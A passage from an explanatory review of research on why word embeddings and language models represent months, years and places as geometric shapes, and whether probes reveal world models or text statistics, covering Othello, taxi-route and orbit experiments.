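Karkada and colleagues proved the general result in 2026. They assume that $P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\tilde C(\text{distance})$, so that after correcting for frequency, the co-occurrence of two words depends only on how far apart they are in time or space. This property is called translation symmetry. If the words are also evenly spaced on a cycle and the vectors are long enough, the centred embeddings are sinusoids:

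$$w_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos \pi x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin \pi x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos 2\pi x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin 2\pi x_i,\ \dots\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of words, and $x_i$ is the position of word $i$ on a cycle that runs from $-1$ to $1$. With the twelve months instead of four words, the two leading coordinates place the words on a circle.

In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months depends mainly on the interval between them and falls off roughly exponentially as that interval grows. The theory gives each wave an amplitude proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}$, where $n$ is the number of cycles a year and $\sigma$ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. With $\sigma = 1$, the one-cycle wave is 1.9 times as large as the two-cycle wave. Slow waves therefore dominate, and a plot of the two leading components shows a clean circle.

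Historical years run along a line with two ends, so their waves have to fit an interval rather than a circle. The two leading components form a horseshoe-shaped curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it. The Wikipedia embeddings for 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curve except for kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that those years do not co-occur with neighbouring years in the usual way. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading patterns vary slowly across the map, as expected if co-occurrence depends on distance. The slow waves also explain why a linear probe can recover dates and coordinates.

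The months result also holds on a much smaller corpus. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, used 17 million words of Wikipedia and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between the predicted and actual positions of the months, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they shuffled the month labels, the similarity fell to 0.35. They also extended the theorem to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, chords co-occur in roughly the same way after a change of key or an exchange of major and minor, and the theory predicted the chord embeddings with a similarity of 0.98. From four astronomy books, they recovered the positions of stars and other celestial objects, which should lie on a sphere, with a similarity of only 0.55, though that is within the range the theory predicts for so little text.

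### The same shapes in a large language model

Word embeddings learn from pairwise counts alone, so those counts unsurprisingly determine their shape. A large language model could in principle learn something quite different. Karkada and colleagues tested their predictions on Gemma 2 2B, Google's two-billion-parameter model. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activations at the last word. The activations for months formed a circle and those for years formed a rippled curve, much as predicted.

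Some of the differences came from how the model processes text. Gemma takes in years one digit at a time, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. Its leading pattern for the states separated names made of two pieces, like "New York", from the rest, and the researchers left this pattern out of their comparison. The theory also doesn't cover some effects of context. In static embeddings, "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. Gemma starts with the same distortion, but when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month, "May" moves towards its place on the circle from one layer to the next.

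The proofs apply only to word-embedding models. For large models, the evidence is that the observed shapes resemble the predicted ones, but a model that had learned how the calendar works might well have a circle too. Even for word embeddings, the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute size. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) brings the mathematics somewhat closer to real language models by deriving a circulant pattern for the weights that a model uses to score the seven weekdays as possible next words.

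A circle in a model's activations is also limited evidence about how the model reasons. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied the similar ring of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. If the ring represented continuous time, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something like Monday night. But mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event. The model's behaviour was nearly constant around each weekday and changed abruptly between them.

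This is compatible with the co-occurrence theory, which predicts only the positions of words, not what happens in the gaps between them. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, all 365 lay along the predicted curve.

### Erasing the link between months

If the circle comes from how often months co-occur, removing every sentence in which two months co-occur should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by making the equivalent change in the co-occurrence matrix. They set the entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words, left all other entries unchanged, and calculated embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word.

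The months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between months were close to the original entries, which the calculation had not used. Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that analogies also still worked after they deleted every sentence containing both words of a related pair, such as "king" and "queen".

The explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" co-occurs with December more than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable $t$, the time of year that a passage is about. Each word $i$ has a peak season $t_i$, and its probability rises and falls around that peak:

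$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,[1 + g(t-t_i)].$$

If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,[1+\tilde K(t_i-t_j)],$$

where $\tilde K$ is the average over the year of the product of the two words' seasonal swings. Suppose every word's probability swings 80% above and below its average, following a cosine. Two words with the same peak then co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance, and two words with peaks half a year apart co-occur 0.68 times as often. Translation symmetry is no longer an assumption here, because it follows from the shared season.

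The seasons example shows why erasing a few entries does so little damage. In this version, each season has ten helper words, such as "snow" for winter, with exactly the same co-occurrences as the season's name. If we set all 16 entries among the four season names to zero and keep the three leading eigenvectors, the names still form a square in the right order, with corners 0.62 from the centre instead of 0.67. The distance is 0.45 with one helper per season, and the names don't form a square without any helpers.

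In a real vocabulary, the seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erased block always has 144 entries, so the damage becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows. In Karkada and colleagues' data, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle of months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not put the months in order.

The circle that the months form in the embedding does not depend on anyone listing them together, because the seasons affect word use across the whole vocabulary. An embedding that mirrors those statistics therefore also captures something about the year itself.

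### Simple correlations come first

The same mathematics predicts the order in which a model learns. In the word-embedding theory of Karkada and colleagues, each pattern stays near zero for a while and then grows quickly to its final size. For a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ and initial variance $s^2$, this takes a time of about

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2}.$$

If $s^2$ is 0.0001 in the seasons example, the constant pattern appears at around time 5, the square at 10 and the saddle at 27. Stopping early would leave the model with only the broad patterns.

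Language models also seem to learn simple patterns first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares the word probabilities from 1,418 snapshots of models at different points in training with those from n-gram models, which predict a word from the $n-1$ words before it. Early in training, the language models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies. They then came to resemble predictions based on one preceding word, then two, and so on, while moving away from the simpler statistics. The same sequence appeared in transformers and in two quite different architectures.

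Three simple measures (word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context) explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities. The test sentences did not appear in the training data, so the result is evidence about generalisation. Much of a model's success on new sentences could therefore come from short-range statistics, although the small unexplained remainder may contain much of what makes large models useful.

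In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) separated the simple and complicated relations that n-grams mix together. They built imitations of a text dataset that kept only the interactions among at most a chosen number of words. Transformers stopped improving on the low-order interactions while still learning the higher-order ones.

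The reason for this is less clear. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, suggests that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that these happen to be simple in natural data. The order also depends on the loss function. In a simplified model of next-word prediction, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that the model learns the strongest patterns first under an ordinary squared loss, but learns them all at once under a suitably weighted version.

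The training task can also change how much data a network needs to learn the deeper structure, even when the structure in the data stays the same. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) studies an artificial grammar in which hidden symbols expand into other symbols, level by level, until they become visible text. A network that predicts the visible symbols needs about $v\,m^{\ell+2}$ examples to discover the hidden symbols at level $\ell$, where $v$ is the number of symbols and $m$ is the number of ways to expand each one. With $v=8$ and $m=4$, that is about 500 examples for level 1, 2,000 for level 2 and 8,000 for level 3. If the network instead predicts its own internal representations, about $v\,m^3$ examples are enough for every level below the top, apart from logarithmic factors.

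### Deriving a scaling law from text

As a language model's training data grow, its loss falls approximately according to a power law, which engineers call a scaling law. If models learn short-range correlations before longer ones, the statistics of the text might determine how quickly the loss falls. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a formula in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

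They measured two properties of a corpus, working with tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads:

- The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.
- Uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. After $n$ tokens, the part that more context could still remove is roughly $n^{-\gamma}$.

In a corpus of $P$ tokens, random noise in the counts is about $P^{-1/2}$. A correlation is detectable only if it is stronger than the noise, so the longest usable distance is the one at which $n^{-\beta} = P^{-1/2}$, which gives $n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$. Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty gives

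$$\text{loss} - \text{minimum loss} \;\propto\; P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

| Corpus | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | Fall in excess loss with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 28% |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each corpus, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates. They did not tune the formula to these learning curves, but they had to estimate $\gamma$ from trained models because nobody can count every possible context directly. Different architectures and a method based on counting word sequences gave consistent values, so $\gamma$ appears to be a property of the text.

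The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use any correlation it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks and simple n-gram models, so the data determine the rate of learning only for networks suited to that data. Their tests covered usable distances of a few tens of tokens, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

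Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of test passages at a larger scale, with models of up to six billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The loss on each token stayed flat for a while, dropped sharply and levelled off again. The drop came at about the same point when they repeated the training from a different random start. Models tended to learn a token earlier if they could predict it from a short context. The smooth scaling law was the sum of these drops. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text whose tokens the model was about to learn, the loss fell 11% faster, which suggests that the order of learning helps cause the overall curve.

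## Do probes find a model of the world or a record of the text?

Word co-occurrence statistics are enough to arrange the months in a circle and the US states roughly by location. A map inside a large language model may therefore show that the model represents where places are, or only that the names of neighbouring places appear near similar words in text. Most of the evidence for such maps comes from probes.

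### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe for latitude and longitude, researchers save a model's activations at the end of each place name. Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, gives 4,096 numbers per name at each layer. If the rows of a table $A$ hold these numbers and the rows of $Y$ hold the true coordinates, a linear probe is the set of weights $W$ that minimises

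$$\lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training places. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

The usual score, calculated on places left out of training, is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

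which compares the probe's squared errors with those from guessing the average, $\bar y$, every time. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Suppose four towns lie at 38, 42, 60 and 64 degrees north. Guessing 51 for all of them gives a total squared error of 500. A probe that misses each town by 5 degrees has a total of 100, so its $R^2$ is 0.8.

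Even a high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. A probe on the fruit grower's network might recover the time of day because shadows affect the pixels, even if the network's choice between apple and pear never depends on the time of day.

The probe may also have done the learning itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's scores on the two tasks its selectivity. A linear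 probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised this design. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the paper concludes that the best solution is a pure memoriser and that the task looks little like language. Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the particular alternative they want to exclude. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have succeeded just by detecting how far into a chain of reasoning a model had got, so one of the controls shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better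 than this control.

Hewitt and Liang's control can detect a probe that memorises, but not one that reads word associations, because those associations are in the activations.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

The best-known maps come from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They compiled six sets of names with known places or dates and trained linear probes on the activations of three sizes of Llama-2 model.

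| Names | What the probe predicts | $R^2$, Llama-2-7B | $R^2$, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,585 places worldwide | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 29,997 US places | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 19,838 places in New York City | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 37,539 historical figures | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 31,321 songs, films and books | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 28,389 news headlines | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

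The probes' scores rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer scored only slightly better, and asking the model for the coordinates before giving the name made little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn more than superficial statistics and have "basic ingredients of a world model".

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised the most important objection themselves, which is that the activations might contain only a separate marker for each country. A probe could then give each marker its country's average latitude and produce what looks like a world map, even though only the probe had learned where the countries were. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own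 predicted position was. For Llama-2-70B, this error rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out, where random guessing would give 50%. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude.

### The same maps from static embeddings

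Barenholtz reran the analysis with static word embeddings in place of Llama-2's activations, keeping the same probes, places and split between training and test. The input for each place was the average of the embeddings of the words in its name, so no network processed the name. In the October 2026 version of the paper, probes on these averages predict the coordinates of places worldwide with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the embeddings, compared with about 0.88 for Llama-2-7B.

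Some of the remaining gap comes from ambiguous names. "Lincoln" has one static embedding for the president, the English city and the capital of Nebraska. So Barenholtz also tried static entity vectors, which give each Wikipedia article its own list of numbers, learned from the words around links to it and from the articles it shares links with. These reached a correlation of 0.79. The table covers the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. Its correlations measure how well each method orders places within the same country, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

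| What the probe reads | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The most damaging comparison is with a predictor that uses no embeddings. Given only the country a place is in, it always predicts that country's average coordinates, and it has an $R^2$ of 0.96. For example, if the first two of the four invented towns are in one country and the last two in another, the country averages are 40 and 62. Guessing those gives a total squared error of 16 and an $R^2$ of 0.97, although it doesn't show which town in either country is further north. The probe with an $R^2$ of 0.8 could have predicted 43,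 37, 65 and 59, which reverses the order within both countries.

A probe could therefore reach an $R^2$ of 0.88 on places worldwide even if the model did little more than sort them into countries. Static embeddings can do some of this sorting from vocabulary alone. Barenholtz found that names of places further east had embeddings closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Dates follow the same pattern. Static entity vectors predict the year of death about as well as Llama-2-7B, and nearly all the variation lies between centuries. Within a century, nothing Barenholtz tested put people in a meaningful order.

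Barenholtz then left whole continents out of the probes' training data. Every representation did worse than guessing the average. The $R^2$ values for latitude and longitude were −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors. This is weaker evidence against a map than it seems, because a probe trained without the Americas is trained on hardly any far-western longitudes, so it may fail to convert the model's coordinates even if they are good. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history instead, the static embeddings again scored below 0, but Llama-2-7B scored 0.19.

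The same baseline applies to claims about inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues reported a direction in the activations of 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from similar sentences without pain. Given one sentence of each kind, the activations rank the one about pain higher 91% to 100% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for averaged static embeddings. The static embeddings do much worse at separating pain from intense pleasure. Barenholtz studied emotions using stories that another language model wrote under instructions never to name the emotion. Static embeddings still picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, because stories about the same emotion, such as grief, share many words.

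### What the larger models add

Barenholtz argues that decoding can't establish that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one. $R^2$ understates the larger models' advantage over static embeddings. Pythia-2.8B and the entity vectors have about the same $R^2$, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. Because $R^2$ uses squared errors, a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent get most of the weight. The comparison also favours the entity vectors because each one already corresponds to a particular Lincoln, for example, whereas a language model has to infer which Lincoln is meant.

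One of Barenholtz's own results suggests that Llama-2-7B encodes more geographic information than the ordinary probe detects. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. When Barenholtz also removed everything that static word embeddings could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. The original probe's weights probably served mainly to get the country right, because that reduces the squared error most.

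Barenholtz also left out Gurnee and Tegmark's US places. Knowing the country doesn't help locate these, but the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.86. Knowing the state might explain much of that score, just as knowing the country explains much of the worldwide score. The New York scores are harder to explain that way, but they are far lower.

### Editing the board inside a network

Interventions give better evidence because they test whether a model uses the information. The standard example is a small transformer trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played so far, without the board or the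 rules.

The Othello network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without any game that opened with one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network.

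Li and colleagues then edited the board by adjusting the network's activations until the probe read, say, a white disc as black. They repeated this at each later layer so that the network could not restore the old disc from the move list. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's most likely moves and counted the mismatches. The average was 2.68 without the edit, because the predictions still suited the old board, and 0.12 with it.

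Li and colleagues also tried boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned from transcripts of legal games which moves go with these boards, so it must apply something like the rules of the game to whatever board its activations represent.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether each disc on the Othello board belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed weighted sum for "black" works on both. Linear probes for black, white and empty had stayed near 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation,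 with an average of 0.10 errors. A probe may therefore fail even when the network holds the relevant information, because the probe's labels don't match how the network encodes it.

Results from smaller networks show that a successful probe can also mislead. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), probes could read the board from a one-layer Othello network, but editing that representation changed the moves in the right way only in a four-layer network.

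Late in a game, OthelloGPT seems to find legal moves both from its internal board and by simpler rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the usual account is that the network first updates the board and then works out the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often has the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the board representation still worked in these positions, so the network seems to keep using the board as well.

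### When co-occurrence stops explaining the result

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used data somewhat closer to ordinary language than Othello games are. Their data was transcripts of conversations between young children and adults, which include notes on what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn from the data that "book" in a note and "book" in speech belong together.

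In a typical test, a note mentions that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured how much the note raised the probability of the spoken word "book", compared with a note about something else, such as a toy:

$$\text{gain} = \log\frac{P(\text{book} \mid \text{note about a book})}{P(\text{book} \mid \text{note about a toy})}.$$

If the two probabilities were 10% and 2%, the gain would be $\log 5$, or about 1.6. Wu and colleagues averaged the gain over 100 nouns. At each stage of training, they also calculated how much of the variation between nouns came from how often the two tokens had appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens.

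Early in training, co-occurrence explained a growing share of the gain, but that share then fell while the gain kept growing. Transformers and Mamba-2, a newer architecture, both behaved this way, whereas an older recurrent design tracked co-occurrence but gained little. Wu and colleagues also found attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that carried information from the note to the point just before the spoken word. Switching off these seven or so heads raised the average surprisal of the correct word (the negative logarithm of its probability) from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made no difference.

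This rules out the idea that the models only memorised frequent pairs. It is weaker evidence against the broader mirroring claim, because a count of shared passages is one of the crudest statistics one can take from a corpus. Two words can be related through many others without ever appearing together, as the circle of months shows. The "environment" in the main experiment is also text, and Wu and colleagues accept that the result could be described as linking symbols to other symbols. They repeated the test with photographs in place of notes and found the same pattern, though with smaller gains.

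### Good directions from a bad street map

Probes matter because a model can predict well without having an accurate model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and a model has to choose a column that isn't full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal.

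Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between pairs of its 4,580 intersections, using only shortest routes for some models, shortest routes under varying traffic for others, and random walks for a third group. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs.

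Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the models treated the city as one consistent map. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same onward routes. If the intersection or destination differs, some onward routes should be possible in one case but not the other.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds current intersection | Same situation treated alike (1 = always) | Differences recognised (1 = all) |
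|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the directions from the random-walk model, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A true map with errors added at the same rate looked much closer to Manhattan. The flaws also affected how well the models handled detours. When random detours replaced 1% of turns, the model trained on shortest routes completed only about two thirds of its journeys. The random-walk model still completed nearly all of its journeys when detours replaced half the turns.

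A probe could therefore find the taxi's position more than 90% of the time in models that had no coherent record of how the streets connect. Gurnee and Tegmark's maps also show positions, and the two researchers accept that positions alone don't amount to a working model of the world. Training data made a large difference too. Othello networks trained on random games did well on the same consistency tests, while those trained on championship games did badly, although standard probes had scored both groups similarly.

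### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a single law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

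The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. The correct formula is Newton's law, $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

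Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave each board a random label, trained the networks on a few examples, and checked whether two sequences of moves that lead to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and so did one with no Othello training. The Othello-trained networks tended to group boards that have the same legal moves. This means the network's internal board is less of a general-purpose model than the editing experiments alone might suggest. The two results are compatible, since a network can use an internal board to predict moves without relying on it when it learns something new.

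*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with gravity to the design of the network. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random initial embedding, so neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Even after training, a linear probe could recover position from the embeddings with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Such a map is too imprecise for calculating a force that depends on distance. Llama-2's world map has a similar $R^2$, which is another reason not to assume that it would support accurate calculations.

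Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newtonian forces instead, because it could no longer fit a curve through the whole orbit. Both solutions predict the planets' positions, so the data alone did not determine which one the network learned.

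### A test that separates the two readings

High decoding accuracy can't show whether a network has a model of the world or a record of the text, because either would produce it. The most informative test changes the state that the network represents, in a case where the usual wording gives no help, and checks whether the network's output reflects all the consequences. Li and colleagues' experiment with impossible boards meets this standard, so Othello, despite having only 64 squares, is the clearest case of a network with a working model of its world.

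There is much less evidence for geography and history. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of a single date-tracking neuron in Llama-2-7B, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. The neuron affects the answer, but a set of associations with the 1960s could have the same effect.

A stricter test would make a change small enough that word associations could not explain the model's new answers. Researchers could shift the represented position of a French town 300 kilometres south and ask the model how far the town is from Paris, Lyon and Marseille. The words that accompany French towns would be of little help in estimating the new distances. If the model had a map and used it, all three answers would change by the right amounts.

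## How much of the structure was put there by people?

Everything a language model learns about France comes from writers who had already decided what to mention and which words to use, whether the model ends up with a map of the country or only a record of how people write about it. On one view, those decisions account for most of what language models can do. On a rival view, text is one of several sources of evidence about the world, and good models trained on any of them become alike because they are all modelling the same world. Much of the evidence fits both views.

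### Words as inherited abstractions

English uses the same number word for seven eggs, seven days and seven sisters, though they have little visible in common. A network that learns from English text gets this grouping ready-made. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) argues that every vocabulary contains thousands of such abstractions, which are much easier to learn than to reinvent. Nearly everyone learns number words along with the rest of their language, though few people, if any, could invent them. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live in a culture that counts.

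On this account, a network that predicts text well enough learns about the world as people perceive and categorise it, because that is what produced the text. Words themselves are then a source of structure in the data. Because people use the word "seven" for both eggs and days, a sentence about seven eggs can help a network predict a sentence about seven days.

Most of the supporting evidence comes from studies of people. Categories are easier to learn when they have names, and people learn rules less well when an experimenter interferes with their use of language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson disagree with this view, arguing that language only communicates thoughts and that thinking doesn't depend on it. Their evidence is that the brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond to numerical tasks or to tasks about other people's beliefs. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language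 can shape an ability during development even if the adult brain handles that ability separately from language.

The most direct test would compare neural networks trained on language with networks trained only on non-linguistic data, using non-verbal versions of the same tasks. Lupyan and colleagues, who report no such experiment, predict that the networks without language could match the intelligence of animals but would struggle with analogies and with reasoning about other people's beliefs.

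### Copying the mind instead of watching the world

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine (2025) asks why models that predict the next word have achieved so much more than models that predict the next video frame. Video seems like better training data, since it shows objects falling, colliding and breaking.

Levine proposes that language models succeed because they observe the results of human thinking and copy them, which would make training on text "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". On this account, they skip the hard step of working out from experience how the world behaves, which a video model has to take. One might instead conclude from their success that their simple training method resembles the way the mind learns, much as physicists accept Hooke's law for springs because it is simple and predicts well.

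The gap between text and video fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two kinds of data differ in other ways. Most of the detail in a video, such as the movement of individual leaves, is irrelevant to any question a user would ask. Researchers also set most tests of general ability in words, which favours models trained on words. The Othello network learned a usable representation of the board from random legal moves, which contain no player's reasoning. Learning to predict a sequence can therefore produce a working model of the process behind it without any human thought to copy, at least when the rules are as simple as Othello's.

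### What text carries about the senses

If language models learn about the world from human descriptions, they should do well on what people describe precisely and badly on what people leave out. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested this in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), using sensations that no language model has had. They gave OpenAI's GPT models pairs of stimuli in written form, such as two sound frequencies or two colour codes, asked how similar each pair would seem, and compared the answers with people's ratings.

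| Sensation | Model with the best reported result | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The low figure for consonants is little evidence about the model, because agreement between two halves of the human raters was only 0.63. For pitch, the models rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do, and their ratings arranged the notes in a spiral with one turn per octave. The researchers had collected the human pitch ratings themselves, so the models could not have memorised them. Shifting the frequencies slightly, so that they no longer matched the standard values for musical notes, did not lower the correlation.

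GPT-4 also accepts images, so its colour ratings could be compared directly across images and text. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.77 when it was given the colours as images and at 0.79 when it was given their names. When it was given only the words that people associate with each colour, the correlation was still 0.53. Text evidently carries much of the structure of colour, but both views predict this, because the colour wheel reflects human eyesight and the physics of light, and people have also written about it at length.

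Colour names separate the two views better. Marjieh and colleagues had people and models name 330 colours, choosing from 15 terms, in English and in Russian, which divides the blues and purples more finely. GPT-4 received the same colour codes in both languages, but when it answered in Russian it separated lighter from darker shades, as Russian speakers do. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, its agreement with people was 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, while two groups of English speakers agreed at 0.73. The colours themselves are the same in both languages, so the different boundaries must come from the speakers. But naming colours means following a human convention, so the result doesn't show that the model also represents the colours differently in the two languages.

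### Smelling a flower and reading about one

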